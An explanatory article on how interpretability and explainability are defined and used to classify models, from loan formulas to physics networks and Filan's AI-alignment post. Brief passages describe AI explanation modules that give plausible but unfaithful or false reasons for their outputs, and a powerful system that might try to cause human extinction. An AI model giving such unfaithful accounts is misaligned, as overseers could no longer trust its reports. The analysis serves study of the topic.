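# Interpretability and explainability as two separate axes: how models, opaque systems and human intuition are classified

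## The two questions and the systems sorted by them

Researchers use the terms interpretability and explainability to describe how well people can understand artificial-intelligence systems, especially machine-learning models. The field that studies these properties is called explainable AI, or XAI. Many writers treat the two words as synonyms. Others distinguish them and sort systems by two questions: how does the system turn its inputs into its outputs, and what accounts for the output? These writers disagree about which word goes with which question, whether a system can do well on one and badly on the other, and where neural networks, language models and human intuition belong.

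### A model and the how-question

A model is a function with fitted parameters. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as f_θ(x), where x is the input, θ the parameters and f_θ(x) the prediction. Training, or fitting, sets θ from earlier data, and θ stays fixed afterward. The definition covers both a law of physics with one measured constant and a neural network with billions of parameters.

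Suppose a bank scores people who want a loan like this:

score = 0.5 × income (in tens of thousands) − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.2 × years employed

and lends to anyone who reaches 2. The input x is three facts about the applicant, and θ is the three weights plus the cut-off. An applicant with an income of 40,000, one missed payment and three years in work scores 2.0 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.8, and the bank turns her down. Without the missed payment she would score 2.6 and get the loan.

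The how-question has a complete answer for the lending formula: multiply, add, and compare the result with 2. The usual term for this is simulatability, meaning that a person can work out a model's output by hand in reasonable time. Porcedda (2023), in *Interpretability Is Not Explainability*, takes the term from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who lists it as one aspect of transparency, alongside decomposability (each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation) and algorithmic transparency (people can understand the training procedure). The lending formula does well on simulatability and decomposability, but its algorithmic transparency can't be judged because the formula doesn't show how the bank got its weights.

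### Two senses of "why"

The bank could give the applicant several true answers when she asks why it refused her. The obvious one is that she missed a payment, but another 4,000 of income would have raised her score to exactly 2, and so would one more year in work. All three answers are true of the same formula, so anyone who gives her "the reason" has chosen one of them.

US credit law requires lenders to give "principal reason" explanations, which highlight the features deemed most relevant to a decision and withhold the others. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) groups these with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the decision to change. A lender can give either kind of explanation without disclosing its model or limiting the model's complexity.

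Suppose the bank does publish the formula. The applicant checks the arithmetic and accepts that the missed payment lowered her score by 0.8. She can still ask why a missed payment should weigh 0.8, as much as 16,000 of income or four years in work, and she can't answer that from the formula. Perhaps people who miss a payment really do default more often, for reasons any banker could explain. Perhaps one branch kept sloppy records and the fitting procedure picked up the errors, or a manager chose the number because it looked about right. The formula and every decision the bank made with it would be the same in each case.

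So "why" can ask for the reasons for this output or for the link between the model and established knowledge. Answering the second request requires domain knowledge, which is what people already know about the subject being modelled (here, who repays loans and what stops the rest). *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) draws the same distinction, noting that a domain expert may fully understand a model and still have no explanation of it in the domain's own terms, such as its known causal relations. The survey counts a model as "explained" only once the expert accepts it on grounds that go beyond the dataset.

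Legal scholars have reached a similar conclusion. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that to know why a model's rules are what they are, one must examine how the model was developed as well as the model itself. Techniques that describe the rules may satisfy existing law and still leave open whether the basis for a decision is defensible. People usually settle that question by intuition, without noticing. Hardly anyone asks about the 0.8 because a penalty for missed payments sounds sensible, but people would question a penalty for applying with a low phone battery even if the statistics behind it were just as good.

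By default, interpretability is how well a person can answer the how-question, and explainability is how well they can answer the why-question in one of its two senses.

### Four other deciders in the same job

The bank could instead use a small decision tree, a flowchart that first checks whether the applicant has missed a payment. If she has, it checks whether she earns more than 50,000; if she hasn't, the threshold is 30,000. Our applicant has missed a payment and earns less than 50,000, so she is refused. The flowchart answers the how-question, and her path through it gives the reasons for her output. A sparse decision tree is the stock example of an interpretable model, though some authors doubt that simplicity always makes a model interpretable. The tree is no better linked to knowledge about lending than the formula is, since it doesn't explain why the threshold is 50,000 rather than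 45,000.

With a table of past cases, the clerk looks up the five earlier borrowers most like the applicant and lends if at least four of them repaid. This procedure can be stated in one sentence and is easy to follow, but it explains little about a decision. Telling the applicant that "three of the five people most like you defaulted" does not identify the missed payment, or anything else about her, as the reason. The parameters are the table's ten thousand rows, and nobody can summarize what the table does in general without going through them. The only link to knowledge about lending is a hunch that similar people repay similarly, and someone must first decide whether a year of employment counts as much as a missed payment in measuring similarity.

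The next system is a deep network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted numbers from the layer before and passes the sum through a fixed curve, called an activation function. The network turns the same three facts into a score using perhaps 50,000 weights. Anyone who has the file can repeat every multiplication and still not understand the score. In the formula, 0.5 is the amount that an extra ten thousand of income adds to the score. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a network's weights, activation functions and layout have no such counterpart in the thing being modelled.

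The network is an opaque system, or black box, which means that a given person cannot follow its workings, because they are secret or because they are too complex. Opacity depends on the person, so a formula that the bank keeps secret is a black box to the applicant but not to the bank. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, but understanding complex workings takes research. One branch of that research, mechanistic interpretability, analyses a trained network's internal computations as features (internal patterns that stand for something), circuits (connected parts that do a job together) or algorithms.

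A language model is a network trained to continue text, and many language models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text that comes before the answer. Given our applicant's file, such a model might write "modest income, one missed payment, so refuse", which has the form of a reason.

The last decider is an experienced loan officer who reads the file and "has a feeling". Intuition is a judgement that arrives without steps the person can report, so he cannot answer the how-question, and nobody else can answer it by looking at his neurons. If pressed for a reason, he will probably say in good faith that the missed payment bothered him. He may be right, or he may be confabulating, which means giving a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. He may well do better than every other decider here on the link to established knowledge, since after twenty years he can explain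 at length why missed payments signal trouble, but that knowledge may not have influenced this refusal. He belongs in the comparison because, as Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* points out, the alternative to a decision by algorithm is a decision by a human being.

### Where an explanation comes from, how far it reaches and whether it is true

People can understand the formula and the tree directly, but they have to analyze the network first. Understanding is intrinsic when it comes from a model's design and post-hoc when it comes from analysis after training. Gambhir and colleagues apply this distinction to both interpretability and explainability. One intrinsic measure is to build the network so that a missed payment can never raise a score. One post-hoc measure is to run the applicant's file through the trained network with and without the missed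 payment and compare the scores.

A popular post-hoc tool is the surrogate, a model trained to reproduce another model's outputs. The bank runs its ten thousand old applications through the network, fits a small tree to the network's decisions, and reads the tree. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes the trade-off between interpretable models and surrogates. A user can in theory see exactly what an interpretable model is doing, but such a model may perform worse. A surrogate can be fitted to whichever technique currently performs best, but its explanation differs from the way the system really operates.

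Explanations also differ in scope. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) defines a local explanation as one about an individual prediction and a global explanation as one about the model's behaviour in general. Confusing the two leads to mistakes even with the lending formula. "The bank refused her because of the missed payment" is a fair local explanation, but the global claim "the bank refuses people who have missed a payment" is false, because someone with the same record and an income of 60,000 scores 3.0 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.8 and gets the loan.

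Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to the user. An explanation can easily have one without the other. If the loan officer is confabulating, his reason is plausible but unfaithful. A printout of all 50,000 weights is completely faithful, but no applicant would feel that it explained the decision.

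A surrogate can be unfaithful and still pass the most natural test, which is how well the simple model approximates the black box. Porcedda calls this fidelity. Suppose the bank's tree agrees with the network on all ten thousand old applications. The tree uses missed payments, but the network might be relying on years of employment, if the people in the bank's records who missed payments were nearly always new to their jobs. Agreement on the old cases doesn't show which of the two the network uses. If someone then applies with fifteen years in one job and a missed payment, and the tree rejects the application while the network approves it, the tree never described the network's process. Mumuni and Mumuni make the general point that post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged but may not follow its true rationale, whereas methods that build in explanation at the design stage improve faithfulness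 but sometimes reduce accuracy.

A faithful account of a model doesn't show that the model is linked to established knowledge. An account could describe the lending formula exactly even if the 0.8 in it were a clerical error.

### How unstable the two words are

The two questions are easier to keep fixed than the terms "interpretability" and "explainability". *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability* (Pieri, Baryannis and Papadakis, 2026) systematically reviews published definitions of both terms. It breaks each definition into small units of meaning and groups the recurring ones under four headings: the AI system, the human user, the interaction between them, and the context. These units include the mapping of inputs to outputs, the user's mental model, time pressure and what is at stake. Existing definitions also differ in how formal, measurable and specific they are, and in how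 far they depend on the user, the domain and the context. The two terms therefore do not separate cleanly in the literature, and Pieri and colleagues describe them as overlapping regions of a space with many dimensions.

This overlap makes it hard to present a two-axis chart as the standard one. It is less of a problem for the two questions themselves, since "how" can be answered fully for the lending formula, while "why 0.8" can't be answered at all. Some of the overlap is probably real and not just loose wording, because with a formula or a tree, people read the reasons for an output directly from the mechanism. They can then use the mechanism to answer both the how-question and one sense of the why-question.

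Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, collected definitions of explainability, interpretability, transparency and understandability. They found that each term had at least one definition that meant how understandable the system is to humans. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study across industry and academia, 10 of 15 interviews tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any specific output. The majority therefore followed the default usage, though the sample was small. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decision making, reverses that usage, assigning "why" to interpretability and "how" to explainability. *GFGE* (2026) redefines the words as names for acts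 that people perform. An analyst interprets a model's behaviour, builds an explanation from it, and gives the explanation to a recipient, who must interpret it in turn.

Four classifications sort systems by similar questions. Gambhir and colleagues plot models on two axes, one for the transparency of a model's structure and one for its scientific content. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, contrast a static property of the model with the justification a system supplies for each output. The US standards agency NIST, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), assigns "how" to explainability and "why" to interpretability. Verhagen and colleagues classify systems as incomprehensible, interpretable or understandable, according to what a system discloses and clarifies to the people who work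 with it.

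## A plane of model structure against scientific content

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler's June 2026 paper, written for physicists who use machine learning, classifies models on two axes. It defines interpretability by a model's structure, as how well a person can understand or approximate its inner workings. It defines explainability by the model's scientific content, as how well a person can map the model onto domain knowledge. Interpretability in this sense addresses the how-question, while explainability addresses the why-question in the sense of how the model connects to established knowledge. The paper has no separate axis for the reasons behind a single output.

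The definitions come from earlier work on dark matter halos, the clumps of invisible matter in which galaxies form. Lucie-Smith, Peiris and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering the building blocks of dark matter halo density profiles*, trained a neural network on simulated halos to predict how density changes from the centre outward. The first half of the network compresses a three-dimensional map of the halo into a few numbers. The second half receives only those numbers and a radius, and returns the density at that radius. Two numbers were enough to predict the density inside the halo's boundary, but predicting it further out took three.

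Lucie-Smith and colleagues interpreted the numbers by calculating the mutual information (a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another) between each number and the halo's density at different radii. This interpretation let them explain the extra number by connecting it to matter still falling into the halo, which astrophysicists already knew something about. They define explainability as the ability to map "the interpretations" onto existing knowledge, so by their definition an explanation requires an interpretation first.

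In the lecture slides *Interpreting “Interpretability” In ML and Physics*, from the November before the paper, Gambhir (2025) adopts as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from ordinary physical models only in size and scope. The paper keeps this axiom, which implies that physicists can ask of a network whatever they ask of a law, and that a classical formula can fail the same tests as a network. For example, astronomers describe a halo's density with a formula that falls off as 1/r near the centre and as 1/r³ in the outskirts. Anyone with school algebra can see what the formula does, but there is no consensus on why halos take that shape. The difference in size still matters, because size is most of what makes a network hard to understand.

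### Newton's law against a neural network

Gambhir's worked example in the slides is a pair of models that predict the motion of heavenly bodies. Both take masses and positions and return forces, and both get their parameters from the same astronomical data. One is Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G × M × m / r²

where M and m are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is the only free parameter. The other is a neural network with a great many weights.

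If the distance between two bodies doubles, r² in Newton's law becomes 4r², so the force drops to a quarter. You can see from the formula that this is true of any two bodies, without entering any numbers. To find the effect in the network, you have to run it at both distances and compare the outputs. The answer would hold only for that pair of bodies at those two distances. The ratio might be 0.25 for one planet and 0.27 for another, and you couldn't predict that by reading the weights.

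If G rises by 1%, every force rises by 1%. Gambhir says this lets him give G a meaning, "strength of gravity", and he treats such meanings as shortcuts to calculation. Raising one of the network's weights by 1% also changes the forces, but nobody can say how without running the network again.

According to the formula, two bodies bound by gravity move in closed orbits whatever the value of G. A planet on a circular orbit moves at a speed of √(GM/r), so a G that is 1% too high gives the same circle at a speed about 0.5% too high. Users can also see from the formula that it is unreliable at tiny distances, because the force grows without limit as r approaches zero. The network may be just as unreliable there, but the user would have to discover that by trial.

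These guarantees apply to the formula, and the planets' actual motion can differ from it. Mercury's orbit doesn't quite close, partly for reasons that only general relativity explains, and Gambhir concedes that Newton's law cannot reproduce relativity's predictions. He expects the network to fit the data better because it is more flexible, and he thinks it is the better choice for an astronomer who wants only accurate positions.

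The example also shows a difference in explainability. Gambhir knows from Galileo how gravity depends on mass, so he can check that part of Newton's law at a glance. To check the network, he would first need a readable approximation of it. One way to find one is symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a larger model's outputs. Whether the search would find Newton's law is an empirical question, and researchers have reached opposite answers.

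*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) fitted a network to 30 years of observed trajectories of the Sun, planets and large moons, then ran symbolic regression on one part of the network and recovered a force law equivalent to Newton's. But the researchers had designed that part to compute the force between each pair of bodies.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a transformer, the network design behind most language models, with no such component built in. After training on simulated orbits, it predicted trajectories accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of true gravitational forces and had it predict the rest, but its predictions were poor. Symbolic regression on the predicted forces produced a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample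 of solar systems. So a model can predict orbits accurately without containing anything a physicist would recognize as gravitation.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their transformer started with no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, its internal map of space was still too rough to give the reliable distance needed to compute 1/r². Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With these changes, a transformer given a long stretch of past positions fitted ellipses to them, as Kepler did, while one given only the most recent positions developed internal representations of force.

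All this supports Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler's repeated claim that interpretability and explainability are modelling choices rather than fixed properties of a type of model. Knowing that a system is a neural network isn't enough to place it on the explainability axis. However, the evidence is limited because everybody in these experiments knew the right answer beforehand, and it's much easier to find Newton's law inside a network when you already know what it looks like.

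### The four quadrants

Gambhir's slides divide the plane into quadrants and fill them one at a time. The table lists his examples alongside models that the later paper describes in the same terms.

| Quadrant | Gambhir's slides, November 2025 | Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable and explainable | First-principles physics models; shallow decision trees; qualitative models | Classical physics models such as Newton's law |
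| Interpretable, not explainable | Look-up tables; high-dimensional linear regressions; "second-principles" models, e.g. of hadronization | Empirical formulas for the density of halos and for how many halos there are of each mass; "second-principles" models of star formation, supernova feedback and hadronization, which count as partly explainable |
| Neither | Proprietary black boxes; very large models; language models | Proprietary models; deep networks with no physics built in |
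| Explainable, not interpretable | "Rare in Physics?" Difficult mathematical functions; surrogate models | In general, none |

"Second-principles" is the authors' half-joking label for models that rest on some physical idea but don't follow from the fundamental laws. Simulations of hadronization, the process by which quarks and gluons turn into the particles that detectors record, are an example. Physicists tune the parameters of these simulations because they can't derive them. You can see the physical idea behind a simulation, but you can't say why a parameter has the value it has. The slides put these models with the unexplainable ones, while the paper puts them in the middle of a spectrum. The quadrants are best treated as rough regions, and Gambhir himself calls interpretability a sliding scale.

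The slides and the paper differ more seriously over whether a model can be explainable but not interpretable. Gambhir wrote in the slides that explanation "usually" requires interpretation, and he listed two possible exceptions with a question mark. In the paper, he and his co-authors say that explainability isn't possible without interpretability.

Some of the placements in the slides don't fit the definitions well. Explainability is a relation between a model and what people know about its subject, so the paper warns that types of model are hard to rank on it. Yet the slides' chart includes "shallow decision trees", which are a type of model. A shallow tree whose splits follow known physics is explainable, but the bank's tree from the previous section is just as shallow and doesn't show why its threshold is 50,000. Gambhir presumably had the physicist's kind of tree in mind, but the placement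 can't be right for shallow trees in general.

A model can also change quadrant without itself changing. In 1619 Kepler's laws were short and clear: planets move in ellipses, they sweep out equal areas in equal times, and the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's semi-major axis. Kepler did not know why they held. About 70 years later Newton derived them from his mechanics and the inverse-square force. In the terms of the 2026 paper, the laws were interpretable from the start and became explainable when Newton published.

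Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, use "interpretability" for something close to what Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler call explainability. They call a learned model interpretable when it can be derived from basic physical principles, or when it supplies an empirical part of a model that can be derived that way. On that definition, Kepler's laws were simple but became interpretable only with Newton. They reviewed 16 works on discovering equations from data and found that nearly all of them treated a short equation as an interpretable one, which they consider a mistake.

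### Why the axes are correlated

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler argue that the two axes are correlated rather than orthogonal, because you can't link a feature of a model to domain knowledge until you have interpreted the feature. For example, Lucie-Smith and colleagues couldn't have connected their extra number with infalling matter while the same information was spread across millions of weights. Interpretability is therefore a precondition for explainability, and often the bottleneck.

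The dependence doesn't run the other way, as the halo formula and Kepler's laws show. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025), a review that Gambhir recommends in his slides, similarly separates interpreting an algorithm from gaining scientific understanding.

The slides say "usually", which describes a correlation between interpretability and explainability and allows exceptions. The paper makes the stronger claim that explainability requires interpretability, which would also produce a correlation. If explainability does require interpretability, no model can be explainable without being interpretable, so one quadrant is empty and the models fill something closer to a triangle.

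Part of the correlation also comes from how the authors drew the chart. They say explainability is hard to rank across types of model, so they used interpretability as the main guide to an approximate ranking. That's reasonable for a diagram, but it means the diagram isn't independent evidence that the two properties go together.

Wetzel and colleagues are less concerned about opacity. They argue that a model's complexity and opacity don't inherently limit how much people can understand from it, partly because deep networks often learn simple internal representations. They add that a surrogate model can teach physicists something even if it is "wrong" in places.

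A physicist might object that nobody learns from a simple representation until someone has extracted it, and that extracting it is interpretation. Interpretation is therefore still required, but a partial interpretation may be enough.

### What each property costs

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler pair each property with something that a modeller gives up to get it. For interpretability, the modeller gives up expressivity, roughly the range of functions a model can reach. They call one model more expressive than another if it can approximate every function that the other can. A large network can approximate Newton's law (away from r = 0) and many other force laws, so it is more expressive than Newton's law.

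On their chart of this trade-off, proprietary models are the least interpretable, because the user doesn't have the function. Deep networks are "barely interpretable", and simpler machine-learning methods, such as ensembles of decision trees, are more so. The most interpretable models are formulas with a handful of parameters, which can fit only the shapes their designer wrote into them. The authors often advise choosing the most interpretable model that is expressive enough for the job.

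How much performance is lost in the trade depends on how you measure it. In Gambhir's field, physicists study jets, sprays of particles from a collision, and try to tell whether a quark or a gluon started each one. Transformers and other large models outperform smaller ones at this on jets from the simulator that supplied their training data. But physicists often want the labels only to measure what fraction of the jets came from quarks. Gambhir reports that smaller models, which were worse at labelling, gave a less biased estimate of that fraction after calibration. He used a second simulator to stand in for real collisions, so the result is suggestive at best, but it does show how a modeller can choose more expressivity than the final measurement needs.

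More explainable models are less adaptable. Adaptability is the breadth of data that a model can fit by adjusting its free parameters. Unlike expressivity, which depends only on the model's design, it is a relation between the model and data. A look-up table is at the adaptable extreme because it can store any dataset. A hypothetical "theory of everything" with no free parameters is at the explainable extreme. Physicists could derive all their other knowledge from it, but it would have zero adaptability, because there would be nothing to adjust if a single observation disagreed with it.

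Real theories have a milder form of this limitation. The Standard Model of particle physics assumes that the laws of physics are the same at every place and time, in every direction and at every steady speed. This assumed symmetry accounts for much of what the theory gets right, but it also stops the theory from fitting data about the universe as a whole, which doesn't have that symmetry.

A constraint that is true of the data can improve a model's accuracy. When Liu and colleagues replaced the binned coordinates with continuous ones, they built in the assumption that nearby points are alike. With noise added in training, the resulting models predicted orbits better than the binned ones at every dataset size they tried. The trade-off with accuracy arises when a constraint is false or when the modeller doesn't know which constraints are true.

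The theory of everything also shows a disagreement with Rowan and Doostan that the Kepler example does not show. They ask whether a model follows *from* deeper principles, so the deepest principles can't be interpreted, and they accept this for Newton's laws. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler let the mapping run in either direction. A theory from which everything else follows has the most possible links to existing knowledge, so it gets the top score for explainability. That score will seem strange to anyone who thinks that explaining something means deriving it from something else.

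### What a goal needs and what a model has

The paper also has a figure that plots scientific goals by how much interpretability and explainability each one needs. It's easy to confuse with the quadrants, which sort models by how much of each property they have. The difference matters most for the quadrant that the paper describes as empty, because a goal can require a lot of explainability and little interpretability even if no model is explainable without being interpretable.

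Their example is a precise measurement of the strength of the strong nuclear force, for which they say explainability is crucial but interpretability is not. This is consistent with their view that interpretability is a precondition of explainability if the measurement needs only a little interpretability, enough to connect the relevant parts of the model with theory. Elsewhere they say that every scientist needs some interpretability, since otherwise a random model from a stranger would be good enough. They think that some explainability is almost always necessary in science, but they allow more exceptions for interpretability, such as fast surrogates for a process that people already understand.

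They also want researchers to decide in advance what they would do with an interpretation once they had it. Suppose symbolic regression on gravitational data gives a potential energy of

V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³

The first term is Newton's. A physicist who knew only Newtonian gravity could blame the search for favoring the wrong kind of formula, lose trust in the model, or conclude that Newton's theory is incomplete. Each response is defensible, so the authors want the criteria fixed before anyone sees the result. The result would also be ambiguous if the search returned plain Newtonian gravity. Gambhir points out that one could then trust the network more, or call it useless for finding what was already known.

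### A ranking on a subjective scale

Both the slides and the paper call interpretability subjective. Gambhir says that in his lecture "interpretable" means interpretable to him, and the paper lets the designer or user decide what they can interpret. The paper still ranks models by interpretability, but warns against taking the ranking as gospel.

Gambhir's definition in the slides depends on whether a person can reproduce or approximate the model with little computation or with low uncertainty. One could test this by giving physicists a model and an input, then timing and marking their predictions. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler don't report such a test, but there is some agreement among experts. Wetzel and colleagues score methods from 1 to 5 for intrinsic interpretability, giving linear regression 5, decision trees 4 and neural networks 1, which is broadly the same order as theirs. But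 these scores are judgements too, and Wetzel and colleagues caution that feeling that one understands a model isn't the same as understanding it. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler also cite, in a footnote, a study in which people did badly at interpreting formal specifications.

The placements also depend heavily on who makes them. Gambhir admits that he can't do the Standard Model's giant integrals, but he calls it "very interpretable" because stories about "virtual particles" give him quick approximations. Those stories work for a particle theorist, but for most other people the Standard Model would sit much nearer to the pseudo-random number generator, which he calls barely interpretable.

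The interpretability axis also measures several things at once. The paper counts access to the model, released code, documentation and reproducibility as parts of interpretability, and says that these are independent of how simple the computation is. A company's secret one-line formula therefore belongs at the uninterpretable extreme, and would move to the other end once the company published it. The axis includes some scientific meaning too, even though the paper defines interpretability as independent of the science. Knowing that forces scale with G fits this definition, but calling G the "strength of gravity" takes some physics, which belongs to explainability under the paper's definitions.

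Neither of the paper's rankings includes human judgement. People appear in the discussion as designers who choose a model and users who try to understand it, and the paper remarks that a language model's chain of thought somewhat mimics human reasoning. Gambhir comes closest to ranking human judgement when he jokes, on the last slide of the lecture, that the human mind is the most uninterpretable neural network of all. He gives no argument for this and doesn't say how explainable the mind would be. Placing a loan officer's hunch on this plane would require treating the officer as a function with parameters fitted to data, an assumption the paper makes only about models.

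## A fixed property of the model against a justification for each output

On Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler's plane, a model can't be explainable unless it is interpretable. Atakishiyev and colleagues had dropped that requirement in 2020, because they treat interpretability as a property of the trained model and explainability as a property of the system's justification of a prediction. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler also want the "why" to link the model to established knowledge, whereas Atakishiyev and colleagues want it to give the reasons for one output. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether a network is explainable even if they agreed on every fact about it.

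### Reading the model and justifying the prediction

In the 2020 framework, an interpretable model is one that a person can read or inspect and then analyze by how its parts fit together. The idea comes from mathematical logic, where each symbol has a fixed meaning and the meaning of a formula follows from its symbols. The bank's lending formula works that way: once you know what "missed payments" and 0.8 stand for, you know what their product does to the score. An image-recognition network does so only partly, because its early layers detect edges and simple shapes, while its later layers detect features that make sense only in relation to the application. Atakishiyev and colleagues therefore want to score each model's interpretability on a spectrum, with small decision trees near the top and deep networks near the bottom.

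The paper calls interpretability static because it concerns the model before it has made any inference. It calls explainability dynamic because a system needs information from the run to give reasons for a prediction. One figure contrasts the "interpretability of a model" with the "explainability of a prediction". Interpretability here means understanding what training produced, while explainability means justifying a decision about a new case. For either one, people may go back to the training data to look for an analogy or for grounds.

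A clerk can read the rules of the bank's small decision tree before anyone applies, so the tree is interpretable. Once our applicant has been refused, her path through the tree explains why, but there is nothing to explain until the tree has made a decision. The small tree does well on both interpretability and explainability, while a deep network does badly on both. Adding an explanation module to the network makes the whole system explainable but leaves the weights as hard to read as before.

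Atakishiyev and colleagues call a model explainable if it can provide explanations without any extra computation. An explanation module computes something, so it has to count as part of the system. Two banks might use the same network and the same tool for explaining its scores. If one builds the tool into its software and the other has an analyst run it when a customer complains, only the first has an explainable system, although both can send the customer the same explanation. This difference makes sense if explainability is a feature of a product, but it has little to do with the network.

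Atakishiyev and colleagues concede that people outside AI don't use the words this way, and normally expect anyone who explains something to understand it fully. They require less, and count even a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that contributed most to a network's classification of an image, as an explanation to some extent. Yet later in the paper they describe saliency maps as superficial "hints", more useful to a developer debugging the system than to its users. If this later description is right, adding a saliency map doesn't make a network explainable to the people affected by its decisions.

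The paper also gives explainability a scale, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. A level 0 system gives no explicit explanation, and a level 1 system gives one. At level 2 the system offers alternative explanations, at level 3 it takes account of who is asking, and at level 4 that person can ask further questions. A bank with a level 1 system would tell our applicant about the missed payment. At level 2 it would add that another 4,000 of income would have been enough, and at level 4 she could ask whether an extra year in work would have helped. Atakishiyev and colleagues support the need to know who is asking by citing a 1983 BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman, pressed on why magnets repel each other, argued that a proper answer depended on what the interviewer already knew.

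None of these attributes concerns the model's internals, so a system with unreadable weights could in principle reach level 4. They also don't cover whether the explanation is true.

### Who does the explaining

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) calls interpretability passive and explainability active. Interpretability is how much sense a model makes to a human observer, and it comes from the model's design. Explainability covers any action or procedure by which a model clarifies its internal functions.

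The passive/active and static/dynamic distinctions differ in what gets explained. Atakishiyev and colleagues want reasons for a prediction, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues want an account of how the model functions, so their active explanation can answer the how-question. A network that produced an accurate diagram of its own circuits on request would be explainable by their definition, even if our applicant couldn't learn from the diagram why she was refused.

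The survey adds that an explanation has to suit a particular audience and be both comprehensible and an accurate proxy for the decision maker. A module that produced fluent but false reasons would fail the accuracy requirement, but nothing in the 2020 definition of an explainable model rules it out. However, the survey doesn't consistently separate interpretability from explainability. It also defines interpretability as the ability to explain or give meaning in terms a human can understand, which sounds like something a model does rather than a fixed property.

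Zachary Lipton drew a similar distinction earlier, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, but he counted both sides as interpretability. The first is transparency, which concerns the question "how does the model work?" The second is post hoc explanation, which concerns the question "what else can the model tell me?" It includes verbal explanations, visualizations and examples, such as pointing out that a tumour looks like other tumours the model has classified as malignant.

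Lipton observes that people have none of the three kinds of transparency he describes. If humans are interpretable at all, it is through post hoc explanation, and they may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. So if a system must be transparent to be interpretable, doctors and loan officers aren't interpretable.

In Lipton's view, post hoc explanations can be informative even when they don't show how the model works. For example, a doctor may find it useful to see similar past cases alongside a diagnosis, however the network reached it.

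Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model learns to choose actions and a second learns to turn the first model's state into a verbal explanation of its strategy. The second model is trained to match explanations that human players gave, so it can learn to sound like a human player even if the first model chose its actions for different reasons.

### Programs, large trees and exam answers

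In March 2020 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan published *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, a forum post about what developers should know before they deploy a powerful system. He wanted them to be able to check whether the system could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He favoured doing this through what he called mechanistic transparency.

A commenter under the post defined mechanistic transparency as understanding a program's internal structure and how it behaves on arbitrary inputs. The commenter contrasted this with the "more typical" meaning of interpretability, which is knowing why an AI did something on a particular input. Filan accepted the definition of mechanistic transparency. He thought "interpretable" had very little specific meaning, but agreed that most work under that name concerned particular inputs.

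Mechanistic transparency is an account of how the whole model works. The commenter used "interpretability" to mean an account of why the model produced a particular output, which is close to what Atakishiyev and colleagues call explainability.

| Source | Understanding how the model works | Accounting for an output |
|---|---|---|
| *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* | Transparency | Post hoc explanation |
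| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Interpretability, or transparency | Explainability, which also covers accounts of how the model works |
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | Interpretability | Explainability |
| The commenter on Filan's post | Mechanistic transparency | Interpretability |

The commenter's four examples of mechanistic transparency were a small decision tree, quicksort, minimax, and an agent that explicitly maximizes expected utility and whose utility function people can understand. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, moving smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, and repeating this within each side. Minimax plays a game by assuming the opponent will always find the best reply and picking the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who knows one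 of these procedures can work out what it will do with untried inputs.

Three other examples were interpretable but not necessarily mechanistically transparent: a large decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method with two-dimensional input, and a person who shows their work on an exam. To take the clearest example, suppose the bank grows its tree until every applicant answers twenty yes-or-no questions. The tree could then have 2²⁰ endpoints, a little over a million, and nobody could foresee how it would treat applicants in general. But our applicant's path still has only twenty steps, and a clerk could print them on one page. Lipton makes the same observation about trees and suggests that simulatability may need two subtypes, one for the size of the model and one for the computation needed for a single prediction.

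The large tree's explanation is certainly faithful, because the twenty answers on the page are the process that produced the decision. The example is therefore good evidence that local and global understanding are separate, since people can account for an output without understanding the whole model. It is weaker evidence that the how-question and the why-question are separate, because someone who follows the applicant's path also learns how the tree handled her file.

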